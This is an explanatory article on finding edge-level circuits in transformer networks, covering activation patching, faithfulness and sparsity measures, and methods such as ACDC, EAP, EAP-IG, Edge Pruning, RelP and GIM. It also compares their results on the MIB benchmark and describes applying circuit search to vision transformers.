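# Edge-level circuits in neural networks: how to find them and test whether they generalise

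## What an edge-level circuit is

An edge-level circuit is a small set of connections inside a neural network that is enough to reproduce one of the network's behaviours, such as recognising a zebra or putting a verb in the plural. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer the steps trained networks compute. Training sets a network's millions or billions of numerical weights but doesn't show what they do, and a circuit helps explain how they produce one particular behaviour.

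Most work on edge-level circuits concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image models. A transformer first turns its input into a list of vectors. For text, it makes one vector per word or word fragment, and for images, a vision transformer makes one per patch, a small square of the image. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP block (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. The network finally outputs logits, one score for each possible answer.

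### Why one connection can change alone

A head or an MLP block does not replace the vector it receives. It adds its own output to that vector, and the running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and at any depth it equals the vectors made from the input plus everything that earlier components have added. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, write the step from layer $\ell$ to the next as a sum, which for one MLP block per layer is

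$$r^{(\ell+1)} = r^{(\ell)} + \sum_{h} a_h^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)}$$

Here $r^{(\ell)}$ is the stream entering the layer, $a_h^{(\ell)}$ is the output of attention head $h$, and $m^{(\ell)}$ is the output of the MLP block. The formula doesn't show that, in the usual design, the MLP block reads the stream after the heads in its layer have written to it, so a head can feed the MLP block in the same layer.

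Suppose a component in layer 9 uses the output of a head in layer 2. Each layer adds its output to a running sum instead of transforming the whole output of the layer before, so the head's output reaches layer 9 as a separate term in that sum. An experimenter can replace that term in the layer 9 component's input without changing the inputs to the other components in layer 9. Later components may still change, but only because the layer 9 component's output has changed.

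The additivity holds only for inputs. A component rescales the sum before using it (layer normalisation, which Elhage and colleagues mostly set aside), and both attention and the MLP block are non-linear. Changing two connections together can therefore have a much larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects, so a set of connections has to be tested together.

### Nodes, edges and circuits

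Researchers treat the network as a graph. Each node is a component, usually one attention head or one MLP block, and each edge is the contribution that one node's output makes to a later node's input through the residual stream. Because the stream carries every output forward, each node has an edge to every node downstream of it (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*). A circuit is a subset of the edges that is enough to reproduce a chosen behaviour to a stated tolerance.

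The number of edges depends on how finely one draws the graph. Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with twelve layers of twelve heads. They give every head three separate inputs: the query and key, which determine which positions it attends to, and the value, which determines what it copies from them. Żukowska and colleagues instead give all the heads in a layer one shared input node. With that change, the same arithmetic gives 2,041 edges for ViT-B, one of their two vision transformers, which has the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 small. So "5% of the edges" can mean about 1,600 connections in one paper and about 100 in another.

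### Swapping contributions between two runs

To test whether an edge matters, one replaces the value it carries. The standard way to get a replacement is to use a clean input, which contains the information the task needs, and a corrupted input, which lacks that information but is otherwise as similar as possible. In text, changing a single word can be enough. For example, changing "The keys on the cabinet" to "The key on the cabinet" changes the correct next word from "are" to "is". Images are harder to corrupt because an object spreads over many patches. Żukowska and colleagues cut the object out and use an inpainting model to fill the hole with plausible background.

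*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes activation patching as three runs of the network. The first run uses the clean input and the second uses the corrupted input, and the activations (the values that the components compute) are stored from both. The third run repeats one of these with a chosen activation replaced by its value from the other run. Putting a corrupted value into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary, while putting a clean value into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient.

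Setting the activation to zero would be simpler, but that value may never occur in normal use, and the network can break for that reason alone. Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that the circuit found may depend on the kind of corruption used, even for the same model and task.

Testing a whole circuit means patching every edge outside it at once. For a receiving node $v$, with clean input $x$ and corrupted input $\tilde{x}$, the patched input is

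$$\text{in}_v = \sum_{u} \left[\, i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x}) \,\right]$$

The sum runs over all nodes $u$ with an edge to $v$, and $r_u$ is what $u$ contributes. The indicator $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ is in the circuit and 0 otherwise. Edges in the circuit carry clean contributions, and all other edges carry corrupted ones.

Take a receiver with three senders, and let single numbers stand in for vectors that really have hundreds of entries.

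| Sender | Clean contribution | Corrupted contribution | Edge in the circuit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 6 | 1 | yes |
| Head B | 2 | 2 | no |
| MLP block C | 3 | 2 | no |

With every edge clean the receiver gets 6 + 2 + 3 = 11, and with every edge corrupted it gets 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. With only A's edge in the circuit it gets 6 + 2 + 2 = 10, which recovers most of the difference between the two.

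Leaving head B out of the circuit makes no difference, because it contributes the same amount in both runs. It might respond to the grass behind the zebra, which is still visible in the inpainted picture. Żukowska and colleagues consider keeping the background an advantage of their corruption, because it directs the search towards the object and away from background cues. It also limits what the circuit can show. If the network uses grass to recognise zebras, the edges that carry this information will seem unnecessary, even though they still supply it throughout the test. The circuit is therefore enough to reproduce the behaviour only while the other edges carry the contents of the corrupted image.

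Hanna and colleagues specify that the "clean" value $r_u(x)$ is the sender's output in the current, patched run, although in the formula it looks like a value copied from the untouched clean run. If head A receives some corrupted input from edges outside the circuit, its output may fall from 6 to 5.5, and the receiver then gets 9.5 instead of 10. Errors accumulate along the route, as they should in a test of whether the circuit can do the task.

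### Faithfulness and sparsity

Faithfulness is how closely the network, restricted in this way to the circuit, matches the full network's performance on the task. Żukowska and colleagues call a circuit faithful if its score falls short of the full network's by no more than a tolerance $\epsilon$. They add that the score should differ from the criterion that selected the edges, and they themselves select by differences in the logit of the target class and evaluate by classification accuracy. Hanna and colleagues put different tasks on one scale with

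$$\frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

where $m$ is the circuit's performance, $b$ the full network's on clean inputs and $b'$ the full network's on corrupted ones. A value of 1 means full recovery and 0 means no better than the corrupted input. If the receiver's input in the table were itself the performance measure, the circuit would score (10 − 5)/(11 − 5), or 0.83.

A circuit can do better than the network it comes from, because some edges work against the right answer and a search can drop them. The two definitions treat such a circuit differently. It passes if the only requirement is a tolerance on the shortfall. On the normalised scale it scores above 1, which shows that the explanation is missing something. Hanna and colleagues rank edges by the absolute size of their estimated effect, to keep those that work against the right answer.

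Sparsity is the fraction of all edges that the circuit keeps, so a lower fraction means a sparser circuit. It should be reported with faithfulness, because the full graph is perfectly faithful but explains nothing. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits that keep 1–2% of the edges and recover at least 85% of performance, a working target that isn't derived from theory.

### What edges add to a list of nodes

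Suppose head A sends output to two later components, $v$ and $w$. Patching the whole node changes what both of them receive. If performance drops, A holds something the task needs, but we can't tell which of the two uses it. Patching one edge at a time shows which. For example, performance may collapse when $v$ loses A's contribution but hardly change when $w$ does. A list of edges therefore shows where information goes, as well as which nodes hold it.

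This matters most for components with several functions. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a neuron in an image network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Removing this neuron to study cat recognition would also damage car recognition, but removing only its connection to a receiver involved in recognising cats may leave car recognition intact. Żukowska and colleagues give this as one of their main arguments for working with edges.

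Many studies lose this gain when they test a circuit, because they keep every outgoing connection of any node the circuit includes. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that in language models this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points over a test that keeps only the selected edges.

An edge is still coarse, because it carries the whole vector that a head or MLP block writes. A list of edges doesn't show which part of that vector the receiver used.

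### From image networks to language models and back

Research on circuits began with vision models. Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a convolutional network (an older design that slides small filters across the picture). Their nodes were features, often single neurons, and their edges were the weights between features, which they read directly from the trained network. They traced how simple curve detectors feed into more refined ones, and got much the same behaviour when they set the weights by hand. Those weights are fixed after training, whereas the edges of a transformer circuit are contributions that vary with the input, and the evidence for them comes from swapping in other values.

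Many researchers then turned to transformers and language, according to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's (2025) survey *Unboxing the Black Box*. Viewing the residual stream as a sum let them treat the model as a graph. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced by hand how GPT-2 small predicts who receives the milk when John and Mary go to the store and John gives it away. Its technique, path patching, changes one head's output, holds the other heads at their original values and records what reaches a chosen receiver. The MLP blocks' outputs can still change, so a "path" in that paper can run through them and is less specific than a single edge.

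A year later, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, which automates the search by patching edges one at a time and discarding those that have little effect. On a task about which years can follow a given year, it kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier manual work had already found all 68.

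In April 2026, Żukowska and colleagues applied this kind of search to vision transformers with a method called Vi-CD (Visual Circuit Discovery). They present it as the first of its kind, although two months earlier *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) had computed graphs of nodes and edges in Gemma-3, a model that takes both images and text. The nodes in those graphs are features, up to 7,500 of them, whereas Vi-CD uses heads and MLP blocks. By September, *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) had extended the approach to speech.

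### Comparing two circuits

The usual measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. If two circuits of 200 edges each share 160, they contain 200 + 200 − 160 = 240 different edges in total, so their similarity is 160/240, or 0.67, even though each circuit has 80% of its edges in the other. Two random sets of 200 edges from a graph of 2,041 would share about 20 and score about 0.05. A difference in size also lowers the score, so a circuit of 100 edges that lies wholly inside one of 200 scores only 0.5.

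When Żukowska and colleagues repeated their search for the same class on different samples of images, the resulting circuits had overlap scores between 0.6 and 0.8. However, overlap does not measure a circuit's quality. Hanna and colleagues found that a circuit can share most of its nodes with a trusted one and still be less faithful, because the few edges it lacks may be important.

### Open questions, and three meanings of "generalise"

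Żukowska and colleagues list four open questions in their discussion. They ask which neurons within an edge carry the most interpretable information, and whether circuit discovery extends beyond classification to tasks such as retrieval (finding the caption that fits a picture) or grounding (finding the part of a picture that a phrase refers to). They also ask how circuits change during training, and how circuit structure relates to robustness under distribution shift, when images differ systematically from the training images. As an application, they suggest using circuits to detect anomalous inputs.

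People use "generalises" for several different claims about a circuit. The most modest is that the circuit holds for new samples of the same data, such as another 128 zebra photographs from the same collection, with the network and task unchanged. Failure would mean that the search had fitted chance features of one batch.

A stronger claim is that a circuit carries over to a new task or another stage of training. A network halfway through training has the same architecture as the finished one but different weights, so the question is whether two networks share a mechanism. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field has no coherent theory of when a finding about one model should hold for another.

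A circuit can also be tested on shifted data, such as pencil drawings of zebras or photos of zebras in fog. The weights stay fixed, but the full network may do worse on these images. Faithfulness compares the circuit's output with the network's, not with the correct answer, so a circuit can stay perfectly faithful on the new images even when both misidentify the animal.

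## How to score edges and decide which to keep

No search can try every possible circuit. Even the coarse graph of ViT-B, with 2,041 edges, has more than $10^{600}$ subsets, so every method takes a shortcut. ACDC deletes edges one at a time and checks the output after each deletion. EAP and its relatives use gradients to estimate how much each edge matters and keep the highest-scoring edges. Edge Pruning trains a weight for every edge.

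Below, $M$ is the performance metric, such as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one, and $L = -M$ is the loss. A positive score means corrupting the edge raises the loss, so the edge helps performance.

A toy case shows how the methods differ. Two edges lead into the same receiver, and each carries 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The metric $M$ is the smaller of their sum and 1, so it is 1 if either or both edges are clean and 0 if neither is. A correct circuit must keep at least one of the two edges, and either one is enough. Real networks also contain this kind of redundancy. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that many edges can be individually dispensable because the computation has other routes to the output.

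### ACDC: delete an edge, check, continue

1. Run the network on the corrupted inputs and store every node's output. Start with a circuit $C$ that contains all the edges.
2. Choose an edge $e$ and run the network on the clean inputs, with corrupted values on $e$ and on every edge deleted so far.
3. Delete $e$ for good if the metric moves by less than a threshold $\tau$. Otherwise put it back.
4. Continue until every edge has had its turn.

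The rule in step 3 is to delete $e$ if

$$|M(C \setminus \{e\}) - M(C)| < \tau$$

Descriptions of ACDC differ on what the threshold limits. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a limit on the effect of each removal, as in the formula. Small losses can then add up. With $\tau = 0.01$, a hundred deletions that each lower the metric by 0.009 lower it by 0.9 in total. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes comparing the metric with the full model's value, which caps the total loss. It is therefore worth checking which rule an ACDC implementation applies.

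In the toy case, ACDC patches the first edge and the metric stays at min(0 + 1, 1) = 1, so it deletes that edge. It then patches the second edge and the metric falls to 0, so it keeps that edge. The resulting circuit is fully faithful and as small as it can be, but which edge it contains depends only on the order of testing. If ACDC had tested the second edge first, it would have kept the first edge instead.

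ACDC-style search needs one forward pass per candidate edge, on whatever batch of inputs the search uses. That means 2,041 passes for ViT-B, few enough for Vi-CD to use this kind of search, and 32,491 for GPT-2 small. Bhaskar and colleagues count 3.88 million edges in CodeLlama-13B, a language model for code, and consider ACDC impractical at that size.

### EAP: one gradient for all the edges

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the separate runs with an estimate. Take an edge from node $u$ to node $v$. Let $z_u$ be what $u$ contributes in the clean run, $z'_u$ what it contributes in the corrupted run, and $h_v$ the input to $v$ in the clean run. Patching the edge changes that input by $z'_u - z_u$. A first-order Taylor expansion treats the loss as a straight line near its current value:

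$$L(h_v + z'_u - z_u) \approx L(h_v) + (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

The last term estimates the change that patching would cause, and EAP uses it as the edge's score:

$$s(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

An edge's score is the activation difference at the sender times the gradient at the receiver. Head A in the earlier table contributed 6 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run, a difference of −5. If the loss falls by 0.2 for each unit increase in the receiver's input, the gradient is −0.2 and the edge scores 1.

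The procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The clean and corrupted forward passes give the differences, and the backward pass from the clean run gives the gradient at every node's input. All edges into $v$ share the same gradient, so each edge then needs only one multiplication.

In the toy case, EAP scores both edges 0 because the metric has zero gradient at the clean sum of 2. Patching either edge alone also changes nothing, so the scores match the single-edge effects exactly, but they are still useless for deciding which edges to keep. EAP can go wrong in two ways. The gradient may be a poor estimate of the effect of patching one edge, and that effect may be a poor guide to what happens when many edges change together. More accurate gradients fix the first error but not the second.

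Syed and colleagues measured the first error on a small model that completes Python documentation. EAP's scores explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects and overestimated them by a factor of about two. For the outliers they examined, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off as the edge moved from its clean to its corrupted value, so a straight line drawn from the clean end overshot the true effect.

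Even so, EAP was better than ACDC at identifying the edges of circuits that people had found by hand on two of three tasks. Sorting edges into important and unimportant needs less precision than estimating their effects. Hand-found circuits are also an imperfect standard, as Syed and colleagues say.

### Why EAP can't use KL divergence

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For circuits, it compares the patched network's output with the full network's. It suits any task because it doesn't require specifying right and wrong answers, and Conmy and colleagues recommended it for ACDC.

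EAP computes its gradient in the unpatched network on the clean input, where the two distributions are identical and the divergence is 0. Divergence is never negative, so this is a minimum, and the gradient of a smooth function is zero at a minimum. Every edge therefore scores 0. For example, with two equally likely answers, shifting the logit difference by a small amount $\delta$ gives a divergence of about $\delta^2/8$. The slope at $\delta = 0$ is 0, even though a shift of 1 produces a divergence of 0.12.

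ACDC avoids this problem because it makes the full change and measures the result. EAP users have to use a task metric such as the logit difference, or take gradients somewhere other than the clean input.

### EAP-IG: average the gradient along the way

Hanna and colleagues took gradients elsewhere. EAP-IG blends the clean and corrupted inputs in several proportions, computes a gradient for each blend and averages them:

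$$s_{\text{IG}}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the clean and corrupted inputs, with each word represented as a vector so that the two inputs can be blended. The gradient is non-zero for most blends even when the loss is KL divergence. Hanna and colleagues use $m = 5$, which takes about five times as much compute as EAP.

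Suppose both toy edges rise from 0 to 1 in step with the blend. The metric rises until each edge reaches 0.5, then stays flat, so the gradient of the loss is −1 for the first half of the blend and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average gradient of −0.5 by the activation difference of −1 gives each edge a score of 0.5. With only five steps, the two edges sum to 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Only two of these sums are below 1, so the average gradient is −0.4 and each edge scores 0.4.

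EAP-IG thus detects that both edges matter, which EAP missed. But it splits the credit equally between them, so their scores don't show that one could replace the other. A cut-off of 0.3 keeps both edges, while a cut-off of 0.6 drops both and takes the metric from 1 to 0.

Comparisons often list two versions of EAP-IG. The one described above is EAP-IG-inputs. EAP-IG-activations instead blends the outputs of the nodes, one layer at a time, so the compute it needs also grows with the number of layers. EAP-GP, a more recent variant, replaces the straight line between the two inputs with a path that follows the model's gradients, to avoid flat regions. According to Seth and colleagues, it takes roughly twice as much compute as EAP-IG for the same number of steps.

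### Edge Pruning: train a mask on all edges at once

Edge Pruning, by Bhaskar and colleagues, chooses edges by optimisation. It freezes the network's weights and gives each edge from $j$ to $i$ a trainable mask $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, a continuous version of the previous section's yes-or-no indicator. The edge carries $z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j$, a blend of what $j$ sends in the current run ($y_j$) and in the corrupted run ($\tilde{y}_j$). Training lowers the KL divergence between the outputs of the masked and full networks, plus a penalty that pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. After training, masks above a cut-off such as 0.5 become 1 and the rest become 0.

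All the masks change together, so an edge's value depends on which others are present, an interaction that EAP ignores. But with softened masks, the final cut-off can remove edges that are needed. If the toy case had three interchangeable edges instead of two, masks of one third each would sum to 1 and give a perfect metric, and the cut-off would then remove all three. Bhaskar and colleagues reduce this danger by sampling each mask from a distribution that puts much of its probability on exactly 0 and exactly 1. They also found it hard to reach high sparsity with edge masks alone, so they added a mask for each node that can switch off all its outgoing edges at once.

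Each training step needs forward and backward passes. It also uses more memory because every node receives its own mixture, so the network has to store the separate outputs of all earlier nodes instead of one running sum.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP on GPT-2 small. They tested the circuits on examples held out from the search, which earlier studies had not done. For indirect object identification (IOI), the task of predicting who receives an object, they used 30 sentence templates. Edge Pruning matched the faithfulness of the next-best method's circuit with 2.65 times fewer edges. It also recovered the exact circuit in two small transformers compiled from known programs. In CodeLlama-13B, it found circuits with 0.04% of the edges, about 1,500, that matched the full model on a task with Boolean expressions.

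### RelP: replace the gradient

Relevance patching leaves EAP's formula alone and changes the backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, start from the observation that gradients become noisy in deep, strongly non-linear networks. They replace the gradient with a coefficient $\rho$ from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that traces an output back through the layers by fixed rules. For an edge, the score becomes

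$$s_{\text{RelP}}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \rho_v$$

Most of the rules treat some quantity as a constant during the backward pass. This quantity is the divisor in layer normalisation, the attention weights in an attention head, and the factor $\Phi(x)$ in the GELU activation function, which multiplies its input $x$ by $\Phi(x)$. Where a layer multiplies two signals, the rule halves the relevance to avoid counting it twice. Scoring still takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

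Rezaei Jafari and colleagues don't cover min(sum, 1), but the GELU rule suggests what would happen in the toy case. We can write the metric as the sum times a factor, which is 0.5 at the clean input because the sum is 2 and the metric is 1. If we hold that factor constant, each edge scores 0.5. This matches the EAP-IG score and takes only one backward pass.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on nodes, rather than edges, using 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight language models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, its scores had a correlation of 0.956 with true patching effects, compared with 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which is mainly about neurons, applies RelP to edges by substituting it for the gradient in both EAP and EAP-IG-inputs.

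The rule for attention causes a bigger problem for edges than for nodes. An edge into a head's query or key can affect the output only by changing the attention weights, so it scores exactly 0 if the backward pass holds those weights constant. A graph with separate query, key and value inputs will then lose all its query and key edges unless the implementation handles attention differently.

### Correcting for interactions

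Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, keep the gradient through the attention weights and try to correct it. Their method, GIM (gradient interaction modifications), targets redundancy inside attention heads. They compare the problem to a firing squad. If either of two soldiers doesn't shoot, the prisoner still dies, so testing one soldier at a time wrongly suggests that neither is responsible.

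An attention head computes a score for each position and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, with the softmax function. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the positions hold the values 1, 1 and 0. Lower the first score and its weight moves to the second position, which holds the same value, so the output doesn't change. For a model output $o$, the gradient with respect to attention score $a_j$ is

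$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial a_j} = w_j \sum_{k \neq j} w_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

where $w_k$ is the weight on position $k$ and $g_k$ is the effect of that weight on the output. If the positions with large weights all have the same effect, the differences are zero and the gradient almost disappears, even though the head depends on those positions. Edin and colleagues found cases of this in every input they examined, between 65 and 1,200 per input on average.

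GIM makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which flattens the weights. With scores of 5, 5 and 0, doubling the temperature raises the weight on the third position from 0.3% to 4%, so the contrast with the other two positions reaches the gradient.
- It holds the divisor in layer normalisation constant, as RelP does. Otherwise, removing one contribution shrinks the divisor and amplifies all the others, which hides part of the loss.
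- It divides the gradient by two where two signals that depend on the same input multiply each other. If an input of 3 becomes a query of 12 and a key of 15, their product is 180. Setting the input to 0 removes 180, but the gradient estimate is 360.

The corrections are rough. Halving is right when a node feeds the query and the key equally, but if a node feeds only one of them, the uncorrected estimate was already right and GIM halves it. Edin and colleagues also chose the temperature by experiment, and they assume that a change always affects all the interacting attention scores, an assumption they call naive. None of the three changes would help in the toy case if the flat region came from an MLP block's activation function.

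### From scores to a circuit

A threshold keeps every edge whose score exceeds a fixed value, so the circuit's size depends on the scores. Top-k keeps the $k$ highest-scoring edges, which makes methods comparable because each gets the same number of edges. A threshold is in the units of the metric, but this is less informative than it seems because individual scores don't add up to the effect of removing many edges at once.

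Ranking edges by signed score picks out the parts of the network that support a behaviour. Ranking by absolute score can also keep edges that work against the answer, which is useful when the circuit is meant to explain everything the network does. Suppose three edges contribute +6, −3 and +1 to a metric and don't interact, so the full network gets 4. The top two by signed score are +6 and +1, which give 7, or 1.75 times the full network's performance. The top two by absolute score are +6 and −3, which give 3, or 0.75 times.

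An edge may help on some inputs and hurt on others, so its mean score depends on the sample. One entry in a 2025 shared task, described later, resampled the training data many times and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign. The same team compromised between ranking by signed score and ranking by absolute value. They filled a fixed share of the circuit with the edges that had the highest positive scores, then chose the rest by absolute value.

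Top-k can also keep edges that have no effect. Suppose an edge from head A to head B ranks 50th, while all of B's outgoing edges rank below 300th. A circuit of 200 edges will include the edge from A to B but none of B's outgoing edges. B's output is then replaced with corrupted values everywhere, so nothing A sends to B gets past B. Edges out of B also have no effect if the circuit keeps none of the edges into B, because all of B's inputs are then corrupted and its outgoing edges carry the same values they would if they were cut.

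Hanna and colleagues therefore remove nodes without parents or children, and repeat until no such nodes remain. This doesn't change the circuit's behaviour, but it makes the reported size accurate. They also found that a greedy search over the scores gives more faithful circuits than taking the highest-scoring edges overall. A simple way to guarantee a connected circuit is to start at the output and repeatedly add the highest-scoring edge that feeds a node already in the circuit.

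### The MIB benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a mechanistic interpretability benchmark to compare such methods on equal terms. Its circuit track covers four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. For each method they build circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. They compute normalised faithfulness $f$ at each size $k$, using the logit difference, and combine the results in two ways:

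$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk \qquad\quad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

CPR (circuit performance ratio) measures how well a circuit performs, so higher is better, even when the circuit outperforms the network. CMD (circuit-model distance) measures how far the circuit's behaviour departs from the network's in either direction, so 0 is best.

EAP-IG-inputs had the best average on both measures. EAP, EAP-IG-activations and a learned mask called UGS (uniform gradient sampling) were close behind on some tasks. Exact patching of each edge did not always score best, although EAP only approximates it. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they ran the slow exact method on fewer examples and because it, like EAP, tests edges independently.

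MIB's leaderboard remains open to new entries. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reported standings on the private test sets in November 2025, after three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Hybrid-Ens averages the scores of three EAP variants and of Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG scores. The "stable signs" entry below drops edges with inconsistent signs, mixes signed and absolute ranking, and chooses edges by integer programming, which optimises the whole selection instead of adding edges greedily. The values below are CMD scores reported by Mueller and colleagues and by Arad and colleagues.

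| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| UGS | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Hybrid-Ens | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Stable signs | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

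Arad and colleagues conclude that no method clearly wins and that the best one depends on the measure. Hybrid-Ens led on CPR, and the stable-signs entry did especially well on CMD. The differences among the leading methods are small, and the multiple-choice scores come from only 50 test questions. On the same questions in Llama-3.1, the stable-signs entry did worse than EAP-IG-inputs (0.45 against 0.14), so its advantage isn't general. Nobody compared the methods' running times.

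Edin and colleagues report a larger gain for GIM, with an average CPR of 2.13 against 1.56 for EAP-IG-inputs. The two methods scored about the same on CMD. Edin and colleagues invented GIM and ran this evaluation themselves, on the public test set. A CPR that far above 1 means that the circuits outperform the network they are meant to explain.

Researchers can run many of these methods from CircuitKIT, a library that Seth and colleagues released in July 2026. It includes thirteen algorithms, with EAP-IG as the recommended default. It lists six, including EAP, EAP-IG, EAP-GP and ACDC, as tested across four model families, but its version of RelP has been validated only on IOI in GPT-2. Its common record format stores scores for nodes or neurons, so anyone who needs a list of edges will need to check that the final output still includes the edge scores.

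### What MIB leaves open

MIB doesn't compare EAP-IG with ACDC, because ACDC is not among its baselines. Hanna and colleagues caution that scoring each edge independently, even by exact patching, may give less accurate circuits than a search like ACDC's. Syed and colleagues found that EAP did better than ACDC, but they measured overlap with circuits found by hand rather than faithfulness.

The choice of metric also limits what the benchmark can show. MIB's logit difference compares only two answers, so a circuit can score well even when a third token has the highest logit. Accuracy requires the correct token to have the highest logit in the whole vocabulary.

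MIB also gives small circuits very little weight. The integrals run over the fraction of edges kept, so circuits with under 5% of the edges cover only a twentieth of the range. A method whose circuits recover nothing at 2% of the edges and everything from 5% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.03, as good as most of the first column in the table. The same method would fail completely in a comparison made only at 2%.

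EAP-IG and ACDC seem most likely to differ when a task can take several parallel routes through the network. EAP-IG divides the credit among the routes, as in the toy case, so top-k may select fragments of many routes without completing any. ACDC tests each edge after the earlier deletions have taken effect, so once the alternatives are gone it has to keep the remaining route. Which route remains can be arbitrary. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly on a copying task in Pythia, a family of language models, it kept different edges that did the same job. ACDC may also find more faithful small circuits than EAP-IG, but this is a conjecture. One could test it by running ACDC on MIB's tasks and reporting faithfulness at each circuit size instead of the integral. The test would have to corrupt the edges outside the circuit in the same way throughout, because that choice alone can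 reverse the ranking of methods, as Seth and colleagues warn.

The two approaches work well together. Syed and colleagues found that running EAP and then ACDC on the surviving edges did better than EAP alone. EAP-IG is the safer choice for the first pass, since ACDC can't restore an edge that EAP has wrongly scored 0 and dropped. If the first pass keeps a generous 10% of GPT-2 small's edges, ACDC takes about 3,250 forward passes instead of 32,491. Researchers should then run an edge-level test on the final circuit at the size they intend to report.

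The passes in this table are for one batch of input pairs.

| Method | Passes needed | Typical failure | Sign of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | One forward pass per edge, plus one corrupted run | Keeps an arbitrary one of several interchangeable edges | The edges change with the order of testing, but faithfulness doesn't |
| EAP | Two forward, one backward | Scores an edge near 0 where the metric is flat | Low-scoring edges have a large effect when patched together; with KL divergence, all scores are 0 |
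| EAP-IG | About $m$ times EAP, usually $m = 5$ | Divides credit among interchangeable edges and keeps or drops them all | Faithfulness stays near 0 as edges are added, then jumps |
| Edge Pruning | Forward and backward passes at every training step | Masks settle between 0 and 1 | Faithfulness drops when the masks become binary |
| RelP | Two forward, one backward | Scores edges into queries and keys as 0 | The circuit contains only value and MLP edges |
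| GIM | Two forward, one backward | Corrects too much or too little for interactions | Scores disagree with the effect of patching the same edges together |

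## Finding a circuit for one image class in a vision transformer

MIB leaves open whether deleting edges one at a time finds better small circuits than gradient methods do. Żukowska and colleagues compared a deletion method, Vi-CD, with two gradient methods, EAP and EAP-IG, on two vision transformers. One is a ViT-B trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled classes. The other is OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, an open version of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. OpenCLIP classifies a photograph by choosing the class name whose text vector is closest to the photograph's vector.

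### Vi-CD step by step

To find a circuit for zebras:

1. Take 128 zebra photographs from ImageNet that the full network classifies correctly.
2. Make a corrupted copy of each one by cutting out the zebra and filling the hole with plausible background.
3. Test the edges one at a time, as ACDC does, and prune an edge if giving it the corrupted value hardly moves the zebra logit.
4. Run the network with only the surviving edges clean, and count how many zebra photographs it still classifies as zebras.

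Żukowska and colleagues set the threshold in step 3 separately for each class and model, aiming for the sparsest circuit that retains over 80% of performance. In ViT-B, the thresholds range from 0.016 for miniature poodles to 0.072 for garbage trucks. In OpenCLIP, they are between about 0.0005 and 0.001, probably because its logits are on a much smaller scale. A threshold that works for one model therefore doesn't help in choosing one for another, and anyone using the method will probably need to try several values per class.

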